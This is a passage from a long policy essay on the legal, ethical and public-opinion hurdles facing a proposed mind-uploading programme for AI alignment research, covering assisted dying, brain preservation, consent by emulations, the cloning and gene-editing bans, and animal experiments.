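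Nectome had not preserved any clients by April 2026. Its standard price is $250,000, and it accepts only people who use assisted dying, because other deaths are too hard to schedule. A customer who wrote about the company thought there was a 45% chance that at least a quarter of its cases would go wrong, but still bought two discount cards.

Other groups start preservation after their members die. Sparks Brain Preservation offers chemical fixation for $45,000 (*Services*) and currently flies technicians to a funeral home. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two largest cryonics organisations, have each stored about 250 people over roughly 50 years, many after long delays. If Song is right about the twelve minutes, very few of these people are good candidates for emulation, unless future software can infer the missing connections.

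### Starting while the heart is beating

An uploading programme would still prefer Nectome's 2018 plan, since it gives the technicians as much time as they need. But Oregon's act only allows a doctor to prescribe a lethal drug, which the patient has to take herself. A technician who replaced Maria's blood with fixative while her heart was beating would be killing her, even if she had already swallowed a fatal dose, because shortening someone's life by half an hour is still killing. Her consent would not be a defence to homicide. Anyone who helped could face a charge of assisting suicide outside the act.

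Maria would also still count as a research subject. An ethics board has to decide whether a study's risks are reasonable given its likely benefits, and it is hard to imagine one approving a procedure that is certain to kill her and has never brought anyone back.

Many doctors would allow preservation to begin earlier than the law does. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians. Respondents considered a patient who had taken the assisted-dying drug, was unconscious and would inevitably die soon. 44% thought it should be legal to begin preservation before her heart stopped if she had requested it, and 29% thought it should not. The Brain Preservation Foundation's online survey found a similar level of support.

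Support was much higher for starting preservation after death (68%) and for giving a dying patient a blood thinner purely to improve preservation (71%). The researchers know of nowhere that permits starting before death.

Two of the three researchers work for organisations involved in preservation, and the third has written a book about abolishing death. They claim that the "vast majority" of doctors consider preservation ethically equivalent to schemes that give dying patients unproven drugs. The actual share was about two thirds, made up of 28% who saw no significant difference and 39% who called the two similarly problematic. The physicians also knew the topic before they chose to take part. Even so, their answers suggest that a programme could probably find enough willing doctors if legislators changed the law.

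### Would another country be easier?

New York recently became the 14th American jurisdiction to authorise assisted dying, and 100 million Americans now live in states that allow it, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026). New York uses the same basic model as Oregon. Other countries have quite different rules:

| Place | Who qualifies | Who gives the drug | Non-residents |
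|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | A capable adult likely to die within six months | The patient | Yes |
| California | A capable adult likely to die within six months | The patient | No |
| Canada | A capable adult with a serious and incurable condition, advanced irreversible decline and intolerable suffering, who need not be dying; mental illness alone does not qualify | Usually a doctor or nurse practitioner | No |
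| Netherlands | A person whose suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement and no reasonable alternative, who need not be dying | Usually a doctor | Rarely |
| Switzerland | A person capable of deciding; the criminal code does not require an illness, but medical guidelines are stricter | The patient | Yes |
| England and Wales (proposed) | A capable adult likely to die within six months | The patient | No |

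In Canada and the Netherlands, a doctor can inject the drugs and the heart normally stops within minutes, which would make it much easier for surgeons to plan around the time of death. But both countries require the patient to be suffering. If Maria were comfortable and cheerful, with five months to live, she could qualify in Oregon but not in the Netherlands, because wanting to be uploaded is not unbearable suffering.

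In Switzerland, assisting a suicide is a crime only if the motive is selfish. A company that charged $250,000 per client would have to worry about prosecution, and so might a programme that wanted a particular person's talents.

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would legalise assisted dying in England and Wales. The House of Commons passed it by 314 votes to 291 in June 2025. Members of the House of Lords then proposed more than 1,000 amendments and were still debating them in committee in early 2026. Like any backbencher's bill, it lapses if Parliament does not pass it before the session ends. The bill allowed up to four years to set up a service, so even if it had passed quickly, it would have been unlikely to help an English volunteer by October 2026.

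### Organ donation after assisted death

Several hundred people in Belgium, the Netherlands, Canada and Spain have donated organs after an assisted death. The patient usually dies in hospital. A doctor injects the drugs, the heart stops, and the staff wait about five minutes to make sure it doesn't restart. The doctor then declares death and the surgeons begin removing the organs.

This timetable would suit brain preservation. If technicians waited five minutes and then took as long as Song's fastest pig operation, they could start pumping after nine and a half minutes, within her twelve-minute limit.

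The safeguards would be harder to copy. The doctors who approve an assisted death are independent of the transplant team, and patients normally decide to die before anyone arranges the donation. This helps ensure that nobody chooses death because a hospital wants their organs. But Maria might choose an assisted death because it would allow better preservation. If she would otherwise have waited for the cancer to kill her, the programme would have given her a reason to die sooner.

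Transplant surgeons must also follow the dead donor rule, which forbids them from killing a patient by removing organs. Some bioethicists would relax it for people who have already chosen an assisted death. Surgeons would remove the organs while the patient was under anaesthetic, and the organs would be in better condition than if they were removed after death. Advocates of early brain preservation make essentially the same argument. No country has accepted it for hearts, which could save identifiable patients within hours, so legislators seem unlikely to accept it for brains that might be useful in a few decades.

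### How far public support extends

People in England strongly support assisted dying for the terminally ill. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Exploring public views on assisted dying* (2024) covers two surveys of about 2,000 people each. In September 2024, 70% wanted to change the law to permit it and 14% did not. Support varied with the patient's condition:

- 70% for someone with a terminal illness who is expected to die within six months
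- 64% for someone with a terminal illness who has twelve months to live
- 56% for someone with a physical condition that is not terminal but is expected to cause intolerable suffering

In its earlier survey, in February, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that only 38% of respondents would let doctors prescribe lethal drugs for mental illness. Overall support for assisted dying barely changed between the two surveys, although the share of people who had recently heard about it rose from 59% to 82%. Opinion on assisted dying therefore seems much more settled than opinion on an AI pause. Support for assisted dying was 82% among people with no religion and 30% among Muslims.

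People who accept assisted dying might be more willing to accept uploading, which would fit the Helsinki result on suicide if it is indeed backwards. But respondents mostly supported assisted dying to end suffering and give patients a choice, whereas the people running an uploading programme would have their own reason to want volunteers. Of seven arguments against changing the law, respondents gave the highest rating to the danger that others might manipulate or pressure vulnerable people into dying. That danger would be easier to believe in if a government urgently needed good brains.

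### Consent at odds of 40%

In the best available survey, neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that a preserved brain could in theory be emulated. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the survey, which went to 312 neuroscientists in 2024 and was completed by about three quarters of them. Respondents estimated the chance that an emulation could accurately reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour if it were built from a detailed structural map of that animal's brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. The median rose from 40% to 62% if researchers also had recordings from the same animal.

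Only 7% of the computational and systems neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists who received the invitation responded. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not attract a disproportionate number of uploading enthusiasts.

The median can also hide deep disagreement. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so a patient could reasonably ask which view her doctor holds.

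People can give informed consent to a procedure that is unlikely to work. Cancer patients join early drug trials with little chance of benefiting, and Maria would be giving up some weeks or months of life for a chance of more. She could rationally accept a 5% chance, but she would need to understand what it was a 5% chance of.

Maria's chance of producing a working emulation must be lower than 40%, because the neuroscientists were assuming ideal preservation and considering what was possible in theory. For example, if there was a 75% chance that the preservation went well and a 50% chance that somebody would eventually build and run the emulation, 40% would fall to 15%. The median neuroscientist did not expect a human emulation until about 2125. Even a perfect emulation might not be conscious, or might not be the same person as Maria.

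A recruiter who told Maria only "40%" would therefore be misleading her. An honest consent form would give separate estimates for preservation, emulation and consciousness, and state that nobody has tested any of them on a human.

Even a well-informed volunteer could face pressure over timing. The researchers would want to scan Maria's brain before illness, strokes or heavy medication affected it, so the programme would benefit if she died early in her last six months. She might want to spend those months with her children. The gap between 40% and 62% would also give researchers a reason to record from her brain while she was alive, which might mean implanting electrodes in a dying woman for the sake of the emulation. An ethics board would have to review this like any other research on a living patient. To protect Maria, someone independent of the programme would need the power to delay or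 cancel the scan.

### Healthy volunteers

Yudkowsky and Soares want people who are clever enough to solve alignment, and very few of those people are terminally ill at any given time. Among a thousand researchers in their forties, perhaps one or two die in a typical year, some of them suddenly. Any particular mathematician chosen for scanning would almost certainly be in good health.

She would not qualify under any of the laws in the table, except possibly Switzerland's. In 2024 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of a doctor who had prescribed a lethal drug to a healthy 86-year-old woman who wanted to die with her seriously ill husband. A mathematician in Switzerland could perhaps find a doctor willing to help, but she would have to take the drug herself, and prosecutors would look closely at the motives of anyone waiting to scan her brain.

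Research ethics codes are even more restrictive. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable the subject. It tentatively exempts researchers who experiment on themselves. That exemption might cover Henry, the scientist in the Helsinki group's story, but not a government programme that recruits other people. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main modern code for medical research, has no such exemption.

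Supporters could point out that society lets soldiers and astronauts risk their lives for the public good. But soldiers and astronauts hope to come home, whereas destructive scanning would certainly destroy the mathematician's brain. Supporters could reply that if people survive uploading, she too would be taking a risk rather than accepting certain death. Legislators would then need a view on the copy objection before they could decide whether they were licensing a dangerous procedure or a killing. Successful emulations of terminally ill volunteers would not settle the question, because an emulation would sincerely report having survived whether or not the volunteer had.

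No known poll covers healthy volunteers. In the Nuffield survey, support was 14 points lower when the patient was suffering but not terminally ill, and it would presumably be much lower still for a healthy person. The programme could instead ask healthy researchers to agree to be preserved if they ever became terminally ill. This would be far easier to defend, but it could add decades to the pause.

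### Could the emulation refuse?

Imagine that Maria signs an agreement to spend ten years working on alignment. Her emulation wakes up, remembers signing, and says no.

If the emulation is Maria, she is entitled to change her mind. People can withdraw from medical research at any time, and courts do not normally force anyone to carry out a contract for personal work. If the emulation is a new person, Maria had no right to sign for that person, just as parents can't sign away their child's working life. The donor's consent might justify the scan, but it does not bind the emulation in either case.

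The programme could reduce the problem by choosing people who want to do the work. Emulations that remembered volunteering might feel obliged to keep their promise, and most might cooperate. But a volunteer can't know how she will feel about living without a body or being the fortieth copy of herself.

Unlike an ordinary employer, the operators could also respond to a refusal by deleting the emulation, restarting her from the original scan and explaining the job more persuasively. They could repeat this until a copy agreed, and that copy would not remember the refusals. Her agreement would then count for very little as consent, even if it was sincere.

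Maria could prohibit this in writing before she died, but she would need someone to enforce it. Nectome intends to give legal control of its preserved clients to a separate nonprofit. An uploading programme could similarly appoint a trustee with access to the computers and the power to stop a run. A government that had halted AI development for the sake of these emulations might be very reluctant to give an outsider that power.

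## What the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing show

No government has had to decide whether to allow mind uploading, but many have ruled on human cloning and on heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that descendants inherit. Americans reject human cloning almost as firmly now as they did in 2001. Opinion on gene editing depends heavily on its purpose, and in some countries that forbid it, most people would allow it to prevent severe disease. Many people once thought in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was against God's will, but it is now ordinary medicine.

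### Dolly and the argument from repugnance

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had put the nucleus of a cell from an adult ewe's udder into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then implanted the embryo in another ewe. They transferred 277 nuclei and got one live lamb.

President Clinton quickly barred federal funding for research on human cloning, although the government wasn't funding any, and gave a bioethics commission ninety days to report. The commission called attempts to clone a human morally unacceptable "at this time", wording that would allow it to change its mind if the technique became safe.

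The best-known case for a permanent ban is Leon Kass's essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, published that June. Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thinks that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. He puts cloning in the same category as incest between a father and his adult daughter. Few people could give a complete argument against such incest, he says, but we don't distrust their horror for that reason.

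He also gives reasons that rely less on feeling. He argues that a cloned child would be "made rather than begotten", and that its parents would have chosen its entire genetic identity in advance.

Kass's critics reply that he has no reliable way to tell wisdom from prejudice. Interracial marriage once disgusted many white Americans, and in 1958 only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between black and white people. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is a poor basis for law because majorities have often directed it at unpopular groups. Cloning also had organised support. *Liberalism and Cloning* recounts that the International Academy of Humanism defended it in 1997 for its "potential benefits".

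The critics are right that Kass needs a further test to tell wise repugnance from unwise, since a feeling can be strong without being wise. However, politicians have to deal with public repugnance whether it is wise or not, so it matters a great deal whether that repugnance lasts.

### Twenty-five years of polls on cloning

Americans' moral disapproval of human cloning has lasted. When Gallup first asked in May 2001, 7% called cloning humans morally acceptable and 88% called it morally wrong. Acceptance rose to 16% in 2018 but was back down to 9% in May 2026, when 86% called it morally wrong.

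Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that over the past two decades Americans have become more accepting of most of the behaviours it tracks, although the trend has recently stalled or reversed. Human cloning remains unusually unpopular, roughly matched only by extramarital affairs, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on either.

Most people seem to object to human cloning for more than the risk of a deformed baby. In a February 2001 Time/CNN poll, reported by Gallup, about a third of those who thought cloning humans was a bad idea gave religious reasons. Another 22% said it interfered with individuality, 22% said people could use it for questionable purposes, and only 14% said the technology was very dangerous. Better safety evidence would not have addressed most of these objections.

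People were much less hostile to cloning for medicine. Gallup found that 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants and 51% favoured cloning adult cells for medical research, so the word "cloning" alone did not repel most respondents. Support was lower for cloning embryos for research (34%) and for cloning meant to produce a baby (8%).

### Why agreement did not produce a treaty

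In a January 2003 Gallup poll, 86% of Americans said that cloning a human being should be illegal. Days earlier, a company linked to a religious movement had claimed without evidence to have produced a cloned baby. Britain had already banned cloning a human being in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it too. The United States still has no federal ban, although some states have their own.

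Congress failed to pass a ban on human cloning because its members disagreed about embryos. Some wanted to ban all human cloning, including creating embryos for research. Others wanted to ban only implanting a cloned embryo in a womb, so that scientists could use cloned embryos to study disease. Kass testified for HR 1644, a bill to ban all human cloning. In the accompanying essay, *Preventing a Brave New World*, he warned that the "eugenic revolution" would have begun once laboratories produced cloned embryos. The House of Representatives passed a complete ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither.

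The same disagreement prevented a proposed UN treaty. In November 2003, Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*. States eventually settled for a non-binding declaration. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reports that 84 countries, fewer than half of the members, voted for it, while 34 voted against, 37 abstained and 36 were absent.

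The declaration's wording was also vague. According to the United Nations, it called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government could read this as condemning all cloning, or only the kinds it considered incompatible with dignity. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, reported that the UK ambassador complained that the declaration was ambiguous and might cause confusion about research.

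Almost every government opposed the birth of cloned babies, but they could not agree on a binding text because some also wanted to stop cloning research and others wanted to protect it. Negotiations over an AI pause with an exemption for uploading could fail for a similar reason, because countries that agreed on the danger of AI could still disagree about whether to protect research on emulated humans.

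### He Jiankui and the bans on gene editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He had altered a gene called CCR5 to try to make them resistant to it. Clinics could already remove the virus from a father's sperm, so the twins didn't need the edit to be born without HIV. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

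Scientists condemned He Jiankui, but many did not reject heritable editing permanently. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of a summit held in Hong Kong that month, who called the risks too great for clinical trials but thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Prominent scientists including Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier then called for a moratorium on heritable editing but supported laboratory research on embryos.

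Most countries with a policy on heritable gene editing prohibit it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 70 prohibited it outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The other 31 had no clear position or no policy on it. The center, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing and employed two of the researchers, concluded that a global agreement could be within reach.

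The Guardian (2026) still gave the figure as 70 in July 2026 and described the prohibitions as laws. But Baylis and colleagues had counted guidelines and codes as well as legislation, so some of the prohibitions may be easier to change than laws. South Africa's position has become less clear since its 2024 research ethics guidelines set conditions for heritable editing. Some bioethicists read these conditions as permission, although the country's health legislation still appears to forbid heritable editing.

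Since 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in the annual budget to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Nobody can lawfully run a trial without the agency's permission, so the clause works as a ban. Some observers told Michigan Public (2025) that the rules could change because the Trump administration favours deregulation and supports reproductive technologies such as IVF.

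### Preventing disease and improving babies

Many people who live under these prohibitions would relax them for severe disease. Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll of 8,688 people in the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy, all of which forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. More respondents supported than opposed doing so when the edit would help eliminate a severe or life-threatening condition, and supporters were a majority in every country except Italy.

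The charity campaigns for more permissive fertility law and welcomed the result. *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, an article in the Center for Genetics and Society's Biopolitical Times, objects that the poll gave respondents almost no information about how editing works and none about its risks. This criticism is fair, and support would probably be lower in a survey that described the possible harms.

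An American survey produced a more hostile result. Renner, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing*, questioned 2,517 adults in October 2025:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gene editing will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| It will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not | 49% | 21% | 31% |
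| Humanity should not have the power to edit the germline | 48% | 22% | 31% |
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to edit the germline | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| I support federal funding for research that involves human gene editing | 41% | 18% | 41% |

Opponents also felt more strongly, with 21% strongly against humanity having the power to edit the germline and 7% strongly in favour. Such an imbalance can matter more to a legislator than the totals, because people with strong feelings are more likely to vote on an issue.

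The American questions were harsher than the European ones, and most were statements that respondents could simply agree with. Renner and colleagues had also told respondents that germline editing could treat diseases and enhance human traits. Surveys that ask about these purposes separately find a large gap in support. *More Than 50% Support Genome Editing To Stop Severe Diseases, Says Poll* (Sample, 2022) reports that in Britain in 2022, 53% supported editing embryos to prevent serious conditions and 36% to prevent milder ones such as asthma, but only a fifth to create designer babies. BioEdge's *Survey: most Americans support editing the human genome* reports a similar difference in the United States in 2017, where about two thirds expressed some support for therapy and one third for enhancement.

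*Public views on gene editing and its uses*, a study with about 1,000 respondents in each of 11 countries, also distinguished editing adults from editing before birth. Most people supported therapy for adults, but they rejected enhancement before birth almost completely and were ambivalent about enhancing adults. Uploading a healthy researcher to make her think faster would be a drastic enhancement of an adult, and the Helsinki group's respondents were similarly lukewarm about Henry's upload.

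### The companies testing the ban

Improved techniques have begun to put pressure on the gene editing bans. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on early human embryos. They detected no chromosomal damage, but Biopolitical Times points out that unintended edits still occurred and that some embryos contained a mixture of edited and unedited cells. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the researchers themselves called clinical use "premature".

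Entrepreneurs have been less patient. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio launched in 2025 with plans for gene-edited babies, but both soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes her plan to collect enough safety data to persuade Congress to drop the FDA restriction. Preventive, a San Francisco company, is doing similar work.

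One of the couples who gave embryos to Origin for research shows why the company's argument might succeed. Nicole Ezra has an inherited disease that fills the digestive system with growths that can turn cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband Asaf got one embryo without the mutation, but the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. The couple have also invested in the company, so they are not neutral, but a politician would find it hard to dismiss their problem.

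Few families need embryo editing to have a healthy child, because clinics can usually screen a couple's embryos and implant a healthy one. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely says that editing would help only a tiny fraction of patients, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue against any use for at least ten years, citing the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. The biologist Paul Knoepfler wants a ten-year moratorium that governments could keep renewing.

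Some critics suspect that the companies are really interested in enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, a gene editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks they are in the business of "baby improvement", which Tie denies. The suspicion could hurt the companies politically because far more people support preventing disease than support enhancement. Advocates of uploading would have trouble denying an interest in enhancement, since Yudkowsky and Soares openly want people who are smarter than anyone alive today.

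### How IVF became normal

Opposition can fade quickly, as it did with IVF. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said IVF was against God's will. In 2001, almost seven in ten said the same of human cloning, so IVF may at first have been about as unpopular as cloning on that measure.

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in July 1978. Within weeks, about 60% of Americans favoured IVF in a Gallup poll. Earlier polls used different questions, so we can't tell exactly how much opinion changed, and some of the change may have happened before her birth. But IVF was much easier to support when people could see a healthy baby and grateful parents than when the baby was hypothetical.

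In 1971, Kass published an article questioning whether IVF was an unethical experiment on the unborn. In a 1997 essay, he complained that people had grown used to IVF and other new forms of reproduction, and quoted a Dostoevsky character saying that man gets used to everything. His complaint is a reason to doubt that repugnance will always last.

Acceptance has since extended to state funding of fertility treatment for infertile people, which 54% of Dutch, 57% of British, 62% of Spanish and 64% of Italian respondents supported in the Ipsos poll. But people can accept IVF without accepting everything that clinics do. Gallup found Americans divided over destroying frozen embryos left over from IVF, which 49% called morally acceptable and 43% called wrong. People who came to accept uploading could similarly remain divided over deleting spare copies.

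### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondrial donation is a more recent example. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. To avoid passing them on, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits DNA from three people. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

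Newspapers called the results of mitochondrial donation "three-parent babies", and it could easily have provoked the same reaction as cloning. The British government moved slowly. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to allow the technique later through regulations. Expert panels then reviewed its safety, while the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which already licensed IVF clinics, consulted the public. Families also campaigned for it, including Sharon Bernardi, who had lost seven children to mitochondrial disease.

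In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 but still had to approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight babies. All were developing normally, although some carried low levels of faulty mitochondria.

The whole process took 17 years, and Parliament voted a decade before the team reported any births. In the United States, the budget clause that blocks edited embryos also blocks mitochondrial donation, because the change is heritable. American families therefore can't use a technique available to British families with the same diseases.

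### What separates the accepted technologies

Four conditions could help explain why IVF and mitochondrial donation won acceptance while cloning did not:

| Technology | Medical need | Healthy children the public could see | Regulator | People who lose from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Little | None | No system for approving it | Almost nobody |
| Heritable gene editing | Strong for a few couples | None with a proven benefit | The FDA cannot consider applications | A few couples |
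| IVF | Strong and common | Louise Brown, in 1978 | No British statutory regulator until 1991 | Millions of infertile people |
| Mitochondrial donation | Strong but rare | None until after the vote | A specialist British regulator | A small number of families |

Medical need fits the pattern best. IVF and mitochondrial donation had a clear medical purpose, cloning had hardly any, and gene editing falls in between, as it does in the polls. The results on cloned organs suggest that people can accept a technology for medical purposes even if they dislike its other uses.

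A regulator and healthy children may partly substitute for each other in making a reproductive technology acceptable. IVF became popular before Britain had a statutory regulator, perhaps because people could see the babies. No British babies had been born through mitochondrial donation when Parliament approved it in 2015, but Parliament could rely on a regulator that had supervised IVF for more than twenty years.

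How many people a ban hurts better explains why it survives than why people want it. Someone who called cloning immoral in 2001 was probably not counting the infertile couples who might have used it. But a politician who wanted to repeal a cloning ban today would find almost nobody who would benefit.

The comparison has only four cases, and these technologies differ in other ways. A country's current practice may also influence public opinion. In the Ipsos poll, an average of 68% of respondents in the UK and the Netherlands, where surrogacy is legal, thought it should be, compared with 43% in Spain and Italy, where it is not. Living where surrogacy is legal may make people more tolerant of it, or more tolerant countries may pass more permissive laws.

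### Where uploading fits

Uploading avoids some of the strongest objections to cloning and gene editing. An adult volunteer can consent to a scan, but a child can't consent to having edited genes or being someone's genetic double. If the volunteer survives as the emulation, uploading hasn't created a new person. A dying volunteer could also describe uploading as treatment, which would make it seem more like IVF.

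That description becomes less convincing once operators start copying her. Kass reassured his readers that "cloning is not Xeroxing", because a clone of Mel Gibson would start life as an ordinary baby. But copying an emulated human would be like photocopying an adult, including her memories and opinions. People who think cloning threatens individuality would have much more reason to object.

Kass said advocates of cloning had proposed using it to replicate people of great genius and to produce sets of identical humans for special missions in peace and war. A programme that copied a brilliant mathematician thousands of times to work on AI alignment would do both. Its supporters could answer that the mission is to prevent human extinction, but the public would then have to judge uploading by how much it feared AI rather than by what the procedure did for the patient.

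A successful emulation might change some minds about uploading, as Louise Brown's birth did about IVF. But anyone could see that Louise Brown was a healthy baby, whereas people who watched an emulation joke with its family would still have to take it on trust that it was conscious. They might also see failures, since cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A confused or frightened emulation could make the public more hostile before a successful one could win it over.

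The pioneers of IVF also had more freedom than an uploading programme would. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund their work in 1971, but they could continue with private money because no law stopped them. An uploading programme would need the state to license the scan, maintain the AI pause and probably pay for the research, all before it had a success comparable to the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. Americans are divided 41% to 41% on state funding for gene editing research, which suggests that public funding for uploading would be controversial even if nobody banned the research.

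The long bans on cloning are weak evidence that humanity could pause AI, because they take almost nothing away from anyone, whereas a halt to AI would affect investors, workers, patients and governments. A ban on mind uploading would be much more like the cloning bans. Hardly anyone would lose anything from it until the technology worked, and opponents of uploading in Congress might only need to add a sentence to the budget each year.

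## Animal experiments in a fast brain emulation programme

An uploading programme would experiment on animals for years before it scanned a volunteer. Experiments on mice would probably cause little political trouble, since even several thousand mice would be a tiny share of those that laboratories already use. Experiments on monkeys could cause much more, because Europeans are far less willing to accept them than experiments on mice, and several governments are trying to reduce animal testing. If the research succeeded, it would also create emulated animals, which might be able to suffer.

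### Why the map and the recording come from one brain

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how they behave. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers try to get both kinds of information. They record a living animal's brain activity, then kill the animal, preserve its brain chemically, and slice and image it. They use some of the recordings to tune a computer model and the rest to check whether the model behaves like the animal.

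A map of one fly's brain can often help researchers explain recordings from another fly, because a fly cell type may consist of a few neurons that do much the same thing in every fly. A mouse cell type, however, includes a huge number of neurons that respond to different things. For this reason, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, argue that researchers have to record activity and map the brain in the same mouse.

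Their own project, MICrONS, shows what this involves. The team used a mouse with an added gene that made its active neurons glow. Surgeons anaesthetised it, removed about a square centimetre of skin from its head and put a window in its skull. In 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each, the mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film and sports clips while a microscope recorded roughly 76,000 neurons. The researchers killed it when it was 87 days old. They cut a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, into nearly 28,000 slices, which took six months to image.

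Researchers work on smaller brains first because they can record and map more of them:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in enough detail to show individual connections |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | About ten whole nervous systems |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, with corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brains |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre |
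| Macaque monkey | About 6 billion | Small samples |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre |

Nobody can record every neuron in a mouse, because light scatters too much to show individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure predicts activity in worms, fish and flies, then test whether the method works in mice. The team thinks it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain, so the method would eventually have to work in people too.

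### How many animals?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many animals a complete emulation programme would use. The MICrONS team operated on 31 mice, shortlisted eight and mapped one. They judged the mice partly on how well their brain tissue was extracted and stained, so at least eight must have died to produce one map.

Recording experiments add to the number of animals used. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one collaboration of 11 laboratories used 115 mice to study brain activity during a single decision-making task.

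*Scaling up connectomics*, a plan from the British research charity Wellcome, proposes mapping a whole mouse brain and many smaller pieces of mouse brain, with recordings of activity or chemical labels for each piece. If "many" meant 100 pieces and each took 31 mice, they would require 3,100 mice. Few people would notice the addition, because British laboratories carried out about 2.6 million animal procedures in 2024.

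The number of animals used could rise if mapping became cheaper. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a Wellcome estimate of $200–300 million to image one mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to correct errors in the computer's tracing. At those prices, laboratories can't map many brains. But experience changes each animal's wiring, so researchers studying memory would like to compare many of them. A well-funded programme that solved the correction problem would probably map as many brains as it could.

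### Would the programme need monkeys?

The published plans don't explicitly require a monkey stage. Zanichelli and colleagues cite some research on monkey brains, but their chapters on individual species go straight from mice to humans. Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* quotes the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, who says that "at the levels of cells and synapses, all mammalian brains are basically the same".

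If Lichtman is right, the techniques for imaging a mouse brain should also work on a human one. A model that predicts activity from structure in mice would less clearly work in people. One study that Zanichelli and colleagues cite found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer connections than those in mouse cortex, so a rule learned from mice might fail in any primate, including humans.

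A human brain is also far larger than a mouse brain. Scanned at a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain would produce about 1 exabyte of data (a billion gigabytes), a marmoset brain 12, a macaque brain 208 and a human brain between 2,000 and 2,800. Engineers would normally want to test their equipment on a brain of intermediate size. And since the first human volunteer would die in the scan, an ethics board would surely ask whether the method had worked on a monkey.

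Chimpanzees would be an even better test, but the programme almost certainly couldn't use them. The European Union bans nearly all experiments on great apes, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015.

### What people think of animal experiments

Each May, Gallup asks Americans whether they consider medical testing on animals morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal. In 2001, 65% called it acceptable, according to Rise for Animals, and 26% called it wrong, according to Physicians Committee's *Medical Testing on Animals ‘Morally Wrong’ Say 44% of Americans* (2017). By 2023, each view had 48% support, according to NAVS's *Recent Gallup Poll Shows the Movement Towards Compassion Continues to Grow*.

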